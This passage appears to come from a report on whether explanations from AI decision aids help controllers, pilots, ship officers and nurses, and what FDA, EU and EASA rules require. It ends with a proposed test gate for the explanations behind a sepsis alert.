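In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination and Hawk passed nothing. The developers revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, and in August it passed everything except safety.

Both agents kept the aircraft the required distance apart throughout, so counting only losses of separation would have given them perfect safety scores. But controllers must also *ensure* separation by giving clearances that remain safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or no further instruction arrives. Hawk's assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

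To check the grading, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently assess each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. The instructors' agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. They graded the agents about as consistently as they graded the trainees.

This framework tests the agents, not their explanations, but it could provide the collection of realistic mistakes, identified by professionals, that studies of explanations need. Evaluators could replay Hawk's six failures to controllers with and without the circles and count how many the controllers caught.

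Bluebird's developers are also trying to build an agent that is easier to explain. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, which links every clearance to a standard tactic for a particular type of conflict. Mallard also simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact, which should help with the weakness that the assessors found. Controllers have only taken part in preliminary walkthroughs, so Mallard's explanations remain largely untested.

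### Pilots and a plausible wrong answer

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator to decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet app, all of which showed a table of airports with their weather, runways and distance.

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The versions of the app that gave recommendations suggested Hanover, the usual alternative. But the app did not account for other flights to Hamburg, which would also divert to Hanover and soon fill it. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering this traffic.

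| Version of the app | What it added to the table | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Up to three suggested airports, with yellow and red highlights on criteria they barely met or failed | 6 of 8 |
| Earlier support | The same kind of highlights, from normal flight onwards, but no suggestions | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Highlights during normal flight, then suggestions | 3 of 8 |

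The difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant (one-sided P = 0.02). Six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked the traffic, even though the researchers had told them that the AI ignored anything missing from the table. EASA would count that information as latent explainability.

Zhang and colleagues designed the earlier support so that pilots would already have a view of the nearby airports when something went wrong. The pilots could then compare a recommendation with their own plan instead of starting from the recommendation and looking for objections. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) says the study showed that this support led to less over-reliance than recommendations did. The numbers are consistent with that, but with eight pilots per group, the difference between six and four, or even six and three, could easily be due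 to chance.

The highlights also influenced pilots when the app made no recommendation. The app marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots considered the wet runways unimportant but still found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot looked more closely at Hanover as a result and said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

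Combining the two kinds of support may have saved pilots time in an emergency. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone (P = 0.073, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Many had already prepared a plan, and the recommendation confirmed it.

The same scenario shows why it is useful to include a group without AI. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would avoid Casablanca, so the researchers had the app recommend it to see how pilots would react to unwelcome advice. Thirty-one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. If everyone had used the AI, the researchers might have concluded that it had changed the pilots' minds.

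No group saw recommendations without highlights, so the study doesn't show whether the highlights increased or reduced over-reliance. Each pilot also worked alone. An airline crew would normally discuss the decision, and a colleague might have mentioned the traffic.

The interviews suggest that explanations should cover what a system takes into account and what it leaves out. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the app considered, such as whether the flying time to an airport included the approach. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A feature-importance chart would not have helped with Hanover, because it can rank only the inputs a system uses, and the traffic was not one of them. A short list of what the conflict-resolution adviser leaves out, such as storms, might prevent more errors than a detailed account of how it weighed everything else.

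### Ship's officers and plant operators

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested contrastive explanations, which give a reason for choosing one option over another. Their system is for people who supervise autonomous ships. A planner adds up seven penalties for each possible manoeuvre, covering collision risk, the rules of navigation and changes of speed or course, and proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The explanation compares this proposal with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, each time giving the single factor on which the proposal has the largest advantage.

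Suppose a turn to starboard has penalties of 2 for collision risk, 0 for breaking the rules and 3 for leaving the planned course, a total of 5. Continuing straight ahead has penalties of 9, 4 and 0, a total of 13. Collision risk accounts for the largest difference, so the explanation would be that the turn keeps the ship further from the other vessel.

This explanation is short and faithful to the planner's calculation, but it is one-sided by design. It never mentions a criterion on which the proposal is worse, such as the change of course in this example. If the planner gives that criterion too little weight, the explanation won't help the supervisor notice.

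Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined each proposal. They rated the explanations useful, but were less certain that the explanations contained enough information to make a decision or helped them react quickly. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough.

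In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers declined the planner's proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a different manoeuvre, even though it would break one of the usual rules. The planner could not communicate with other ships, so an explanation of its costs could not address the officers' main concern. The study did not test the planner without explanations, and four participants are enough only for a formative evaluation.

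Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked for opinions in a larger study, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Their online survey of seafarers and nautical students received 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains or officers of the watch. Respondents assessed two encounters, then saw an AI assistant's decision with scores for the importance of speed and rudder.

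Most respondents said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. This is a weak test of the explanations, because the assistant was always right and most respondents had already judged the situation correctly. Their trust in the assistant was about the same in light and heavy traffic, but they never saw it make a mistake. In their written answers, they worried that sensors might be faulty and that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic themselves.

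Comparable studies with nuclear operators are hard to find. *Let people fail!* (2024) used a simulated nuclear power plant, where participants could ask an AI agent what it would do at each step. But the researchers chose non-experts so that the information would be new to them. The results can't be assumed to hold for trained operators, who know the plant and its procedures.

None of the studies described here tested train drivers, rail dispatchers or people who run chemical plants. The explanations for industrial controllers described earlier came closest, but engineers, psychologists and a mathematician rated them.

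### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the conflict-resolution adviser, it would have to include an estimate of how often a faulty clearance reaches a crew. This depends on what share of the adviser's proposals are faulty and what share of the faulty ones controllers accept. If one proposal in 1,000 is faulty and controllers accept a fifth of those, one proposal in 5,000 leads to a faulty clearance. Explanations can lower this rate only by helping controllers accept fewer faulty proposals, and they could also raise it.

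| What the safety case has to establish | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system gives faulty advice | Carvell and colleagues' grading of two agents | Enough hours of realistic traffic to estimate a rate |
| How often operators accept faulty advice with and without the explanation | Zhang and colleagues' test with Hanover | A group that saw recommendations without highlights |
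| Whether the explanation distracts operators from other work | Cartocci and colleagues' workload index | A record of missed calls and late responses |
| Whether operators still check the advice after months of use | None of these studies | Repeated tests of the same operators over time |

The existing figures are too imprecise for this purpose. Six of eight pilots were over-reliant, which is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 93%. By the calculation used earlier for nurses, 59 controllers in a row would have to reject a faulty clearance to show that no more than 5% would accept it. MAHALO and the heat-map experiment together had 56 participants, ten of whom were students.

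Reaching such numbers through separate experiments is expensive. Controllers already take refresher training in simulators, so an air traffic control company could add one faulty proposal to each session, show the explanation to half of the controllers, and collect the evidence over a year or two.

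## What do regulators require before an explanation is put into use?

None of the rules described here requires a developer to show that an explanation improves decisions. Some call for tests in which clinicians or pilots use the whole product, but these tests are designed to find dangerous mistakes in its use, and the explanation is only one part of the display.

Rules can impose three duties. For the sepsis alert, a developer may have to provide information, such as the measurements that raised the score. It may have to make that information understandable, for instance by using plain language. Or it may have to test nurses to prove that they understand it. A developer can often comply with a law that requires understandable outputs by providing a clear screen and manual that no nurse has tried, even though such a law can seem to require testing.

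### Critical tasks and 15 users per group

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring evidence from users. Its human factors validation tests whether the intended users can operate a device's final design without errors that could cause serious harm. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes how to run such a test. The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, mainly to update definitions, and didn't change its expectations for testing, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

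A company first lists the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could seriously harm someone. For the sepsis alert, these might include noticing the alert and deciding whether to examine the patient. The test should cover every one of these tasks, and the company defines in advance what counts as success in each.

The test should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or differ in ways that could affect how they use it. Nurses and doctors would probably be separate groups for the sepsis alert, so its test would need at least 30 participants. A test this small is better at finding common problems than at showing that serious errors are rare.

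The conditions are stricter than in many of the academic studies described earlier. Participants should live in the US and, with rare exceptions, not work for the manufacturer. They should receive only the training that real users would get, then have a break before the test, because people forget some of what they learn. The setting should include whatever might interfere on a real ward, such as dim lighting, other alarms and competing tasks. Participants may not think aloud, because people don't do that at work. The evaluators watch what participants do and interview them afterwards, but can't use their opinions as a substitute for observing them.

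Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that evaluators can't observe in users' behaviour, such as when not to use a device, so they ask open, neutrally worded questions. They could ask nurses what the list of measurements beside a sepsis score means, or what the score doesn't take into account. These questions are the closest the process comes to testing whether users understand an explanation.

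The test has no pass mark. The company traces each error and close call to its cause and judges how much harm could result. It can't deal with a serious error by promising a fix in the next version, or by adding instructions or training without testing whether they help. If serious errors persist, the company has to show that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

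### Does the test cover the explanation?

Device companies test an on-screen explanation as part of the user interface. Research Collective's *Revised Human Factors Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's revised definition of a user interface includes displays, alarms and device logic.

The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices is more specific, though it is not in force. It mentions heat maps as a feature that users might switch on or off. The FDA asks companies to describe how such features could affect users' decisions, but a company could do this without testing the effect. The FDA also wants important information to be "functionally comprehensible". It supports transparency partly on the grounds that it can more than double people's willingness to use a device, but greater willingness is not evidence of safer use.

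How much the validation test reveals about an explanation depends on how the company defines the tasks. Nurses who obey every false alert will pass if the task is to respond within ten minutes, but they will probably fail if it is to recognise an alert caused by a mistyped temperature, unless something on the screen helps them notice. The company decides which tasks are critical through its risk analysis, although FDA reviewers can question it. The guidance also doesn't call for an AI-only condition, so a pass shows that people can use the display safely but not that the reasons on it made them safer.

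A separate guidance document, which the FDA has applied since 1 August 2026, determines how much of this evidence a company should submit. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A company that is modifying a device asks whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. If it affects none of them, a brief summary is enough.
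2. Otherwise, or if the device is new, the company looks for critical tasks that are new or affected. If there are none, it explains why.
3. If there are some, it considers how long people have used similar interfaces, how complex this one is and how well existing safeguards work. It then decides whether to submit a validation test.

In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) advises companies that choose not to submit their results to be ready to share them anyway, because FDA reviewers expect to see them.

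A new sepsis alert would probably need a full report, but an update to its model might not. In one of the FDA's examples, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut without changing the interface, and a summary is enough. By the same reasoning, a company might retrain a sepsis model so that nurses see different reasons for its alerts, and submit no new evidence that nurses understand those reasons. The FDA could object that device logic is now part of the interface, but its example treats the interface as unchanged even though the algorithm is different.

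### Decision support that avoids device regulation

Some software avoids these requirements because US law doesn't class it as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
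2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

Under the fourth criterion, software must come with an explanation to be exempt. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and anything missing from the patient's data. It also recommends that they use plain language and put the most relevant information first. In one example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA would regulate it as a device because, among other omissions, it doesn't show the doctor which variables most influenced its suggestions.

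Developers therefore have to provide understandable information, but seldom have to prove that anyone understands it. The guidance says only, "In some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing". It doesn't specify how many users to test or what counts as passing. A doctor who could review the basis of a recommendation may also not do so. The FDA recognises this risk of over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and says it increases when people have to act urgently. It responds mainly by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption.

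The sepsis alert therefore can't qualify, however good its explanation is. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if the prediction were for the next 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington, points out that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

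The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which could include those that write rationales. In August 2026, it requested views on such devices in a discussion paper that imposes no duties (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act has more on interpreting AI outputs than the American rules do, but it doesn't specify a test with users. It places duties on providers, who develop high-risk systems or have them developed, and on deployers, the organisations that use them.

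Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must be clear, complete and comprehensible to deployers. They must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider might therefore comply without giving a reason for each alert, if deployers can interpret the alerts another way. For a sepsis alert, the deployer is the hospital rather than the nurse, so instructions that the hospital's specialists understand may satisfy Article 13 even if they don't help staff on the ward.

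Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. Its design must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do several things:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- disregard or override its output

This comes close to describing appropriate reliance. The article doesn't require providers to test whether nurses can achieve it, though a careful provider would. Article 9 does require providers to test their systems against measures they define in advance, but it doesn't require users to take part.

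Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, not to the professionals who make it. An affected person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

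The right to an explanation covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes triage of emergency patients but not ward alerts in general. Critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, is on the list but excluded from the right. Nobody has to check whether the person understood the explanation.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the applications in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws.

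The sepsis alert would normally fall under the 2028 date, because under EU law such software counts as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for complying with the Act. A provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The standards could still make testing with users part of complying with Article 14. Hospitals already have a duty to support their staff's AI literacy. That might mean training nurses to use the alert, but the duty doesn't require the supplier to test the explanation.

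### Usability engineering under IEC 62366-1

In Europe, medical-device law is the main reason to test medical software with users. The law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge, training and working conditions. Manufacturers commonly do this by following IEC 62366-1, an international standard for usability engineering.

The manufacturer first describes the intended users, the setting and the job. It then identifies which features of the interface affect safety, what errors users might make with them, and how those errors could cause harm. The standard calls these sequences of events hazard-related use scenarios. In one scenario for the sepsis alert, a nurse sees a fast pulse listed as the main reason, attributes it to recent surgery and dismisses the alert, although the patient has sepsis.

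After formative evaluations of early designs, the manufacturer runs a summative evaluation of selected scenarios, normally with representative users, to get evidence that people can use the final interface safely. If users still make dangerous errors, the manufacturer has to find the causes and improve the design. If further improvement isn't necessary or practicable, the manufacturer has to assess the remaining risk.

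The process in the IEC 62366 standard closely resembles the FDA's, but the standard sets no number of participants. *What is an appropriate sample size?* notes that regulators who rely on the standard still implicitly expect manufacturers to follow prevailing practice.

Both processes focus on errors in using a device, so they may miss over-reliance. If a nurse correctly reads a wrong score and acts on it, the manufacturer could class this as a model failure and examine it only with accuracy tests. Those tests would count the wrong scores but not show whether the explanation made nurses more likely to believe them, and the usability test might not include any wrong scores.

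### How certification tests flight-deck displays

European aviation rules already provide for testing displays with crews, whether or not the displays use AI. CS 25.1302, part of EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes, covers installed equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can do their tasks safely, both with that equipment alone and together with the rest of the flight deck.

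The rule requires information to be clear, unambiguous and usable in the time a task allows. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage the kinds of error likely in service.

Under its guidance, EASA accepts several kinds of evidence, from comparison with an approved design to trials in a mock-up, a simulator or the aircraft itself. New, complex or highly integrated equipment needs closer scrutiny. If a manufacturer built a system into the flight deck that recommends diversion airports, crews might test it on simulated flights with a sick passenger, a closed airport or a fault in the system's data. Observers would record what the crews misread, whether they noticed and how they recovered. An explanation that misled crews would count against the design, even though CS 25.1302 doesn't mention AI explanations.

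The requirement on managing errors might also cover over-reliance. A manufacturer could have trouble showing compliance if its own trials turned out like the Hanover scenario, in which most pilots shown recommendations followed a poor one. However, CS 25.1302 wouldn't cover the app in that study, because the app ran on a tablet and the rule applies only to installed equipment. The rule also doesn't set a minimum number of pilots or require a comparison with crews who see no explanation.

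CS 25.1302 doesn't apply to controllers' equipment either. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a company providing air traffic services must assess the safety of any change to its functional system, which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. An assessment of the conflict-resolution adviser would have to cover how controllers use it, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test of the explanations.

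### EASA's AI rules are still proposals

EASA's objectives for operational explainability could fill part of this gap, but they are not binding. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act don't apply directly to aviation. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain aviation rules.

EASA published its first proposal for doing this, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposed specifications would support AI in the areas of aviation identified in Article 108 and could later extend to others. It then published proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

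EASA also planned a second rulemaking proposal for 2026 but had apparently not published it by September. In a paper for a conference that month, EASA listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work but did not mention a second proposal.

That paper indicates how demanding the eventual rules might be. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also links the amount of evidence to how much people rely on the AI. For example, an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

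EASA's condition resembles the FDA's exemption but is stricter. The FDA requires only that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, while EASA requires someone to actually verify the output. Software that displays its reasons could meet the FDA's condition even if nobody reads them, but it could not meet EASA's.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who takes part in tests | What the tests cover | Stage | Does failure block approval? |
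|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors validation | At least 15 people from each distinct user group | All critical tasks, on the final design | Before the company applies to sell the device, if the FDA needs the results | It can, unless the company justifies the remaining risk |
| FDA exemption for decision support | Usually nobody | In some cases, whether professionals can review the basis of a recommendation | Before release, at the developer's discretion | There is no approval to block, but software that fails the criteria counts as a device |
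| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The Act doesn't specify any users | The provider's own measures; the Act doesn't prescribe a test of understanding | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Breaching the articles can, but the Act sets no user test to fail |
| IEC 62366-1, under EU medical-device law | Normally representative users, with no set number | Selected hazard-related use scenarios | At the end of interface design | It can, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
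| CS 25.1302 | Qualified, trained flight crew where the evidence includes trials, with no set number | Tasks with installed equipment, including recovery from errors | During aircraft certification | Yes, if the manufacturer can't show compliance |
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373, for air traffic control | The regulation doesn't specify any users | The safety of the whole change, including people and procedures | Before the change enters service | It can, if the safety assessment is inadequate |
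| EASA's proposed AI rules | Not settled | Not settled | Not yet in force | Not yet |

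## Should explanations be withheld until users have validated them?

An organisation can be stricter than its regulator. A hospital could refuse to show nurses the reasons behind a sepsis alert until the display had passed a test with nurses. This would be a deployment gate, a rule that something may not be used until it passes a stated test. Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on what counts as passing, and on what patients gain or lose while the hospital waits for the result.

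### Four policies

With no gate, the hospital releases the explanation along with the software and fixes problems as staff report them. A formative gate requires designers to try the display with a few users and fix any serious problems, but sets no target. An explanation gate compares users who see the explanation with users who see only the AI's output, and blocks the explanation if the results breach a limit set in advance. A joint gate tests the user and the system together, regardless of what the explanation contributes.

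| Policy | What the sepsis display has to pass | A fault that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Nothing | Nurses misread the display from the first day |
| Formative gate | A few nurses work through difficult alerts, and the designers fix what misleads them | A clear, popular display that makes nurses believe more false alerts |
| Explanation gate | Nurses who see the reasons accept few or no more false alerts than nurses who see only the score | A harmless explanation of a score too inaccurate to be useful |
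| Joint gate | Nurses using the whole system make better decisions than nurses without it | An explanation that makes a good system somewhat worse |

Suppose nurses make the right decision for 70% of patients unaided, 82% with the AI's score alone, and 78% with the score and its explanation. If approval requires only that the score and explanation together improve on unaided decisions, the system passes, even though nurses would make more correct decisions if the hospital removed the explanation.

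### The case for a gate

An explanation is part of the interface, and organisations already test interfaces before people depend on them. Explanations warrant a trial even though not every label and colour gets one, because an explanation gives the reader a reason to believe the output. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites reviews of high-stakes work in which explanations promoted over-reliance by seeming to confirm a wrong answer. It also reports a concern that conversational systems may make this worse because their answers are so fluent. For example, a nurse who questioned a false alert could receive a smooth reply to every doubt.

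*To explain or not to explain?* reports that some experiments suggest explanations make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the same point and cites Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models. That example is weaker than it sounds, because clinicians did no better when they saw the biased predictions without heat maps, so withholding the heat maps would not have helped.

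Other experiments favour explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites one in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. The experts who saw heat maps were also more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. These mixed results are a stronger reason to require validation by users than uniformly bad results would be. If explanations always did harm, a hospital could leave them out, but since some help and others don't, it has to find out whether the ones it has bought help.

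Harm may also go unnoticed once the explanation is in use. On a ward with 80 false alerts a month, nurses might accept 30% of them without an explanation and 35% with one, which would raise the number accepted from 24 to 28. Chance commonly moves such a figure by four in either direction, so nobody looking at the monthly totals would suspect the explanation. Monitoring could eventually reveal the change, but it would need many months of data and something to compare them with.

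### The case against a gate

The most practical objection is that experts are scarce. Validating an explanation before release can require hundreds of nurses, and hospitals may be unable to spare them from the wards for a simulation. The supplier could instead run a single study across many hospitals, with each hospital adding a small local check. Full testing could also be reserved for explanations that could do serious harm. Neither approach helps a small hospital that has built its own software, which may have to settle for requiring a formative test and then releasing the explanations cautiously.

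Researchers also haven't settled how to measure explainability. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe defining it and standardising its assessment as continuing challenges. This would be a serious problem if explanations had to earn good ratings before release. When Bergomi and colleagues had pairs of clinicians rate the same explanations, no pair reached a weighted kappa of 0.4 for any of the three methods, so whether an explanation passed could depend on which clinicians rated it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring what users do. They can record whether a nurse accepted an alert that an expert panel had judged false without having to define explainability, as long as the panel was right.

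Models may also change faster than studies can be completed. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that clinical trials are slow and expensive and can quickly become outdated. If a study takes a year and the supplier updates its model every four months, the results will describe a version that nobody uses. But a hospital doesn't have to accept every update immediately, and earlier results may still apply if an update barely changes the explanations. If a supplier changes its explanations too often for anyone to test them, it has no evidence that they help.

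Withholding a useful explanation also does harm. If heat maps improve accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, a department that reads 1,000 scans while it waits for a study will get about 47 more of them wrong than it would have with the heat maps. But this estimate assumes that the explanation helps, which the study would test. In most of the experiments with clinicians, the gain was smaller or undetectable. The department also still has the AI's output while it waits. Clinicians who want an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague could still see it after deciding, when it can no longer sway them.

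Hatherley and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection. They argue that doctors rely on each other's explanations even though these are often biased or overconfident and may not describe how the doctor really reached a judgement, and they ask why AI explanations should meet a higher standard. One reason is that a doctor has trained for years, and colleagues who know how reliable she is can question her. Another is that a misleading display repeats the same mistake on every ward that uses it, while a doctor who explains sepsis in a misleading way affects only her own patients.

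### Should hospitals validate the model instead?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to give clinicians the reassurance they want about individual patients. They favour rigorously validating the model across many different populations instead. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their view, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but clinicians often have to judge the explanation of a single case by intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, the clinician can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also cautions against requiring post-hoc explanations.

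*“Just” accuracy?* discusses a broader argument that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. London holds that demonstrated accuracy matters more than explanation, because medicine often works without anyone knowing why. He writes that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two models because it can't explain how that model works will leave some patients undiagnosed.

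*“Just” accuracy?* accepts that medical knowledge is uncertain but argues that fairness can still require an explanation when AI helps allocate scarce resources. If a hospital refuses someone its last intensive care bed, the model's accuracy on other patients may not be enough to justify the decision to that person.

Cinà and colleagues reply that a hospital can have both validation and explanations. They also think the problem with heat maps applies less to health records, where each input has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that a high glucose reading drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense. Developers can use explanations to reject an implausible model before spending money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues compare AI with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because operators have to understand how the machines can fail.

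Most of this dispute is about whether a model must come with an explanation, whereas a gate determines whether users should see an explanation that already exists. Ghassemi and colleagues, like London, argue that a well-validated model can be acceptable without reasons. If they are right, a hospital can release the score alone when the explanation fails validation.

Cinà and colleagues show that explanations may be valuable, but they don't show that any particular explanation is. Their preference for evidence also counts against exempting explanations from testing. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory about how the disease returned, which trials later proved wrong. The reason shown beside a sepsis alert could also be plausible but wrong, so it should be tested too.

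Validating the model alone is not enough either, because patients benefit only from what staff do with its output. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), including London, later took account of this in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*. They compare a model to a drug, which helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients. They call the model and everything needed to use it well an "intervention ensemble", and want developers to show that the whole ensemble is better than the alternatives.

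According to research that McCradden and colleagues cite, the success of Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system, depended heavily on nurses who encouraged care teams to notice and respond to its output. A test of the model's accuracy would not have measured the nurses' contribution. Another study they cite found that clinicians often felt no need to know how a model reached its predictions, but held mistaken beliefs about what it could do.

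This is a strong argument for a joint gate, and IDx-DR, an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, shows how to set one. Before judging its accuracy, its developers decided that it had to detect more than 75% of the people with the disease and correctly clear more than 77.5% of those without it. McCradden and colleagues point out that the trial still didn't test whether patients' health improved. A joint gate for the sepsis alert would set minimum results in advance for nurses' decisions, and ideally for patients' outcomes. It should also include an AI-only group.

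### Which explanations need the strictest test?

Testing every explanation equally would waste experts' time. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities offers a way to choose which ones need more testing. Its principle of proportionality matches the effort put into assurance to the safety risk and to people's reliance on the AI. EASA's *Concept Paper* applies this principle by adjusting its objectives to the system's level of automation and the criticality of the component that contains the model. It treats these separately because even a Level 1A system, which only supplies information, can be safety-critical. For now, EASA will not accept AI components at the highest levels of criticality.

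The principle adapts well to explanations, though EASA didn't write it as a rule for them. The first two questions are how much harm would follow if the user accepted a wrong output, and whether anyone checks the output by other means before it takes effect. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) suggests a third, which is how easily the user can check the output. It cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than accepting it blindly. A nurse can check a temperature reading in a minute with a thermometer, but checking a paragraph of medical reasoning might take longer than examining the patient.

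| Explanation | Possible harm and chance to check | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a clearance in live traffic | Aircraft come too close; the controller has little time and nobody else checks | Explanation gate and joint gate, with independent evaluators |
| Language-model rationale for a sepsis alert | Wrong treatment or none; slow to check | Explanation gate with a tight limit, and joint gate |
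| List of measurements behind a sepsis alert | The same harm, but quick to check | Explanation gate using results from several hospitals, and joint gate |
| Reason for a maintenance schedule that a planner rebuilds independently | Delay; the planner checks everything | Formative gate |
| Record for investigators after an incident | No immediate decision to sway; time to check | Tests of faithfulness, and a formative gate |

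Having the chance to check something shouldn't count as the independent verification EASA has in mind. Reading the adviser's reason and finding it sensible shouldn't count either, because the reason came from the system the controller is supposed to be checking. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) also argues that the minimum standard should depend on the clinical situation and its risks, but it discusses how much explanation to provide, not how thoroughly to test it.

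### A gate for the sepsis alert

EASA's *Concept Paper* says an applicant should ensure that a system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". No study could prove that. A hospital can instead decide how much extra over-reliance it would tolerate, and write a gate that an explanation can pass:

> Nurses judge past alerts that a panel has classified as true or false. They see either the score alone or the score with its explanation. The explanation passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise in acceptance of false alerts, compared with the score alone, is below 5 percentage points.

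Accepting an alert here means calling a doctor to start treatment for sepsis. The confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the results. Judging the explanation by the upper end of this range prevents it from passing just because the study was too small to detect harm.

| Observed rise | 95% interval | Result | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | −1 to 4 | Pass | Release the explanation and monitor it |
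| 2 points | −3 to 7 | Fail, because a rise above 5 points remains possible | Collect more data, or release the score alone |
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | Fail, because the rise is clearly too large | Redesign the explanation, or release the score alone |

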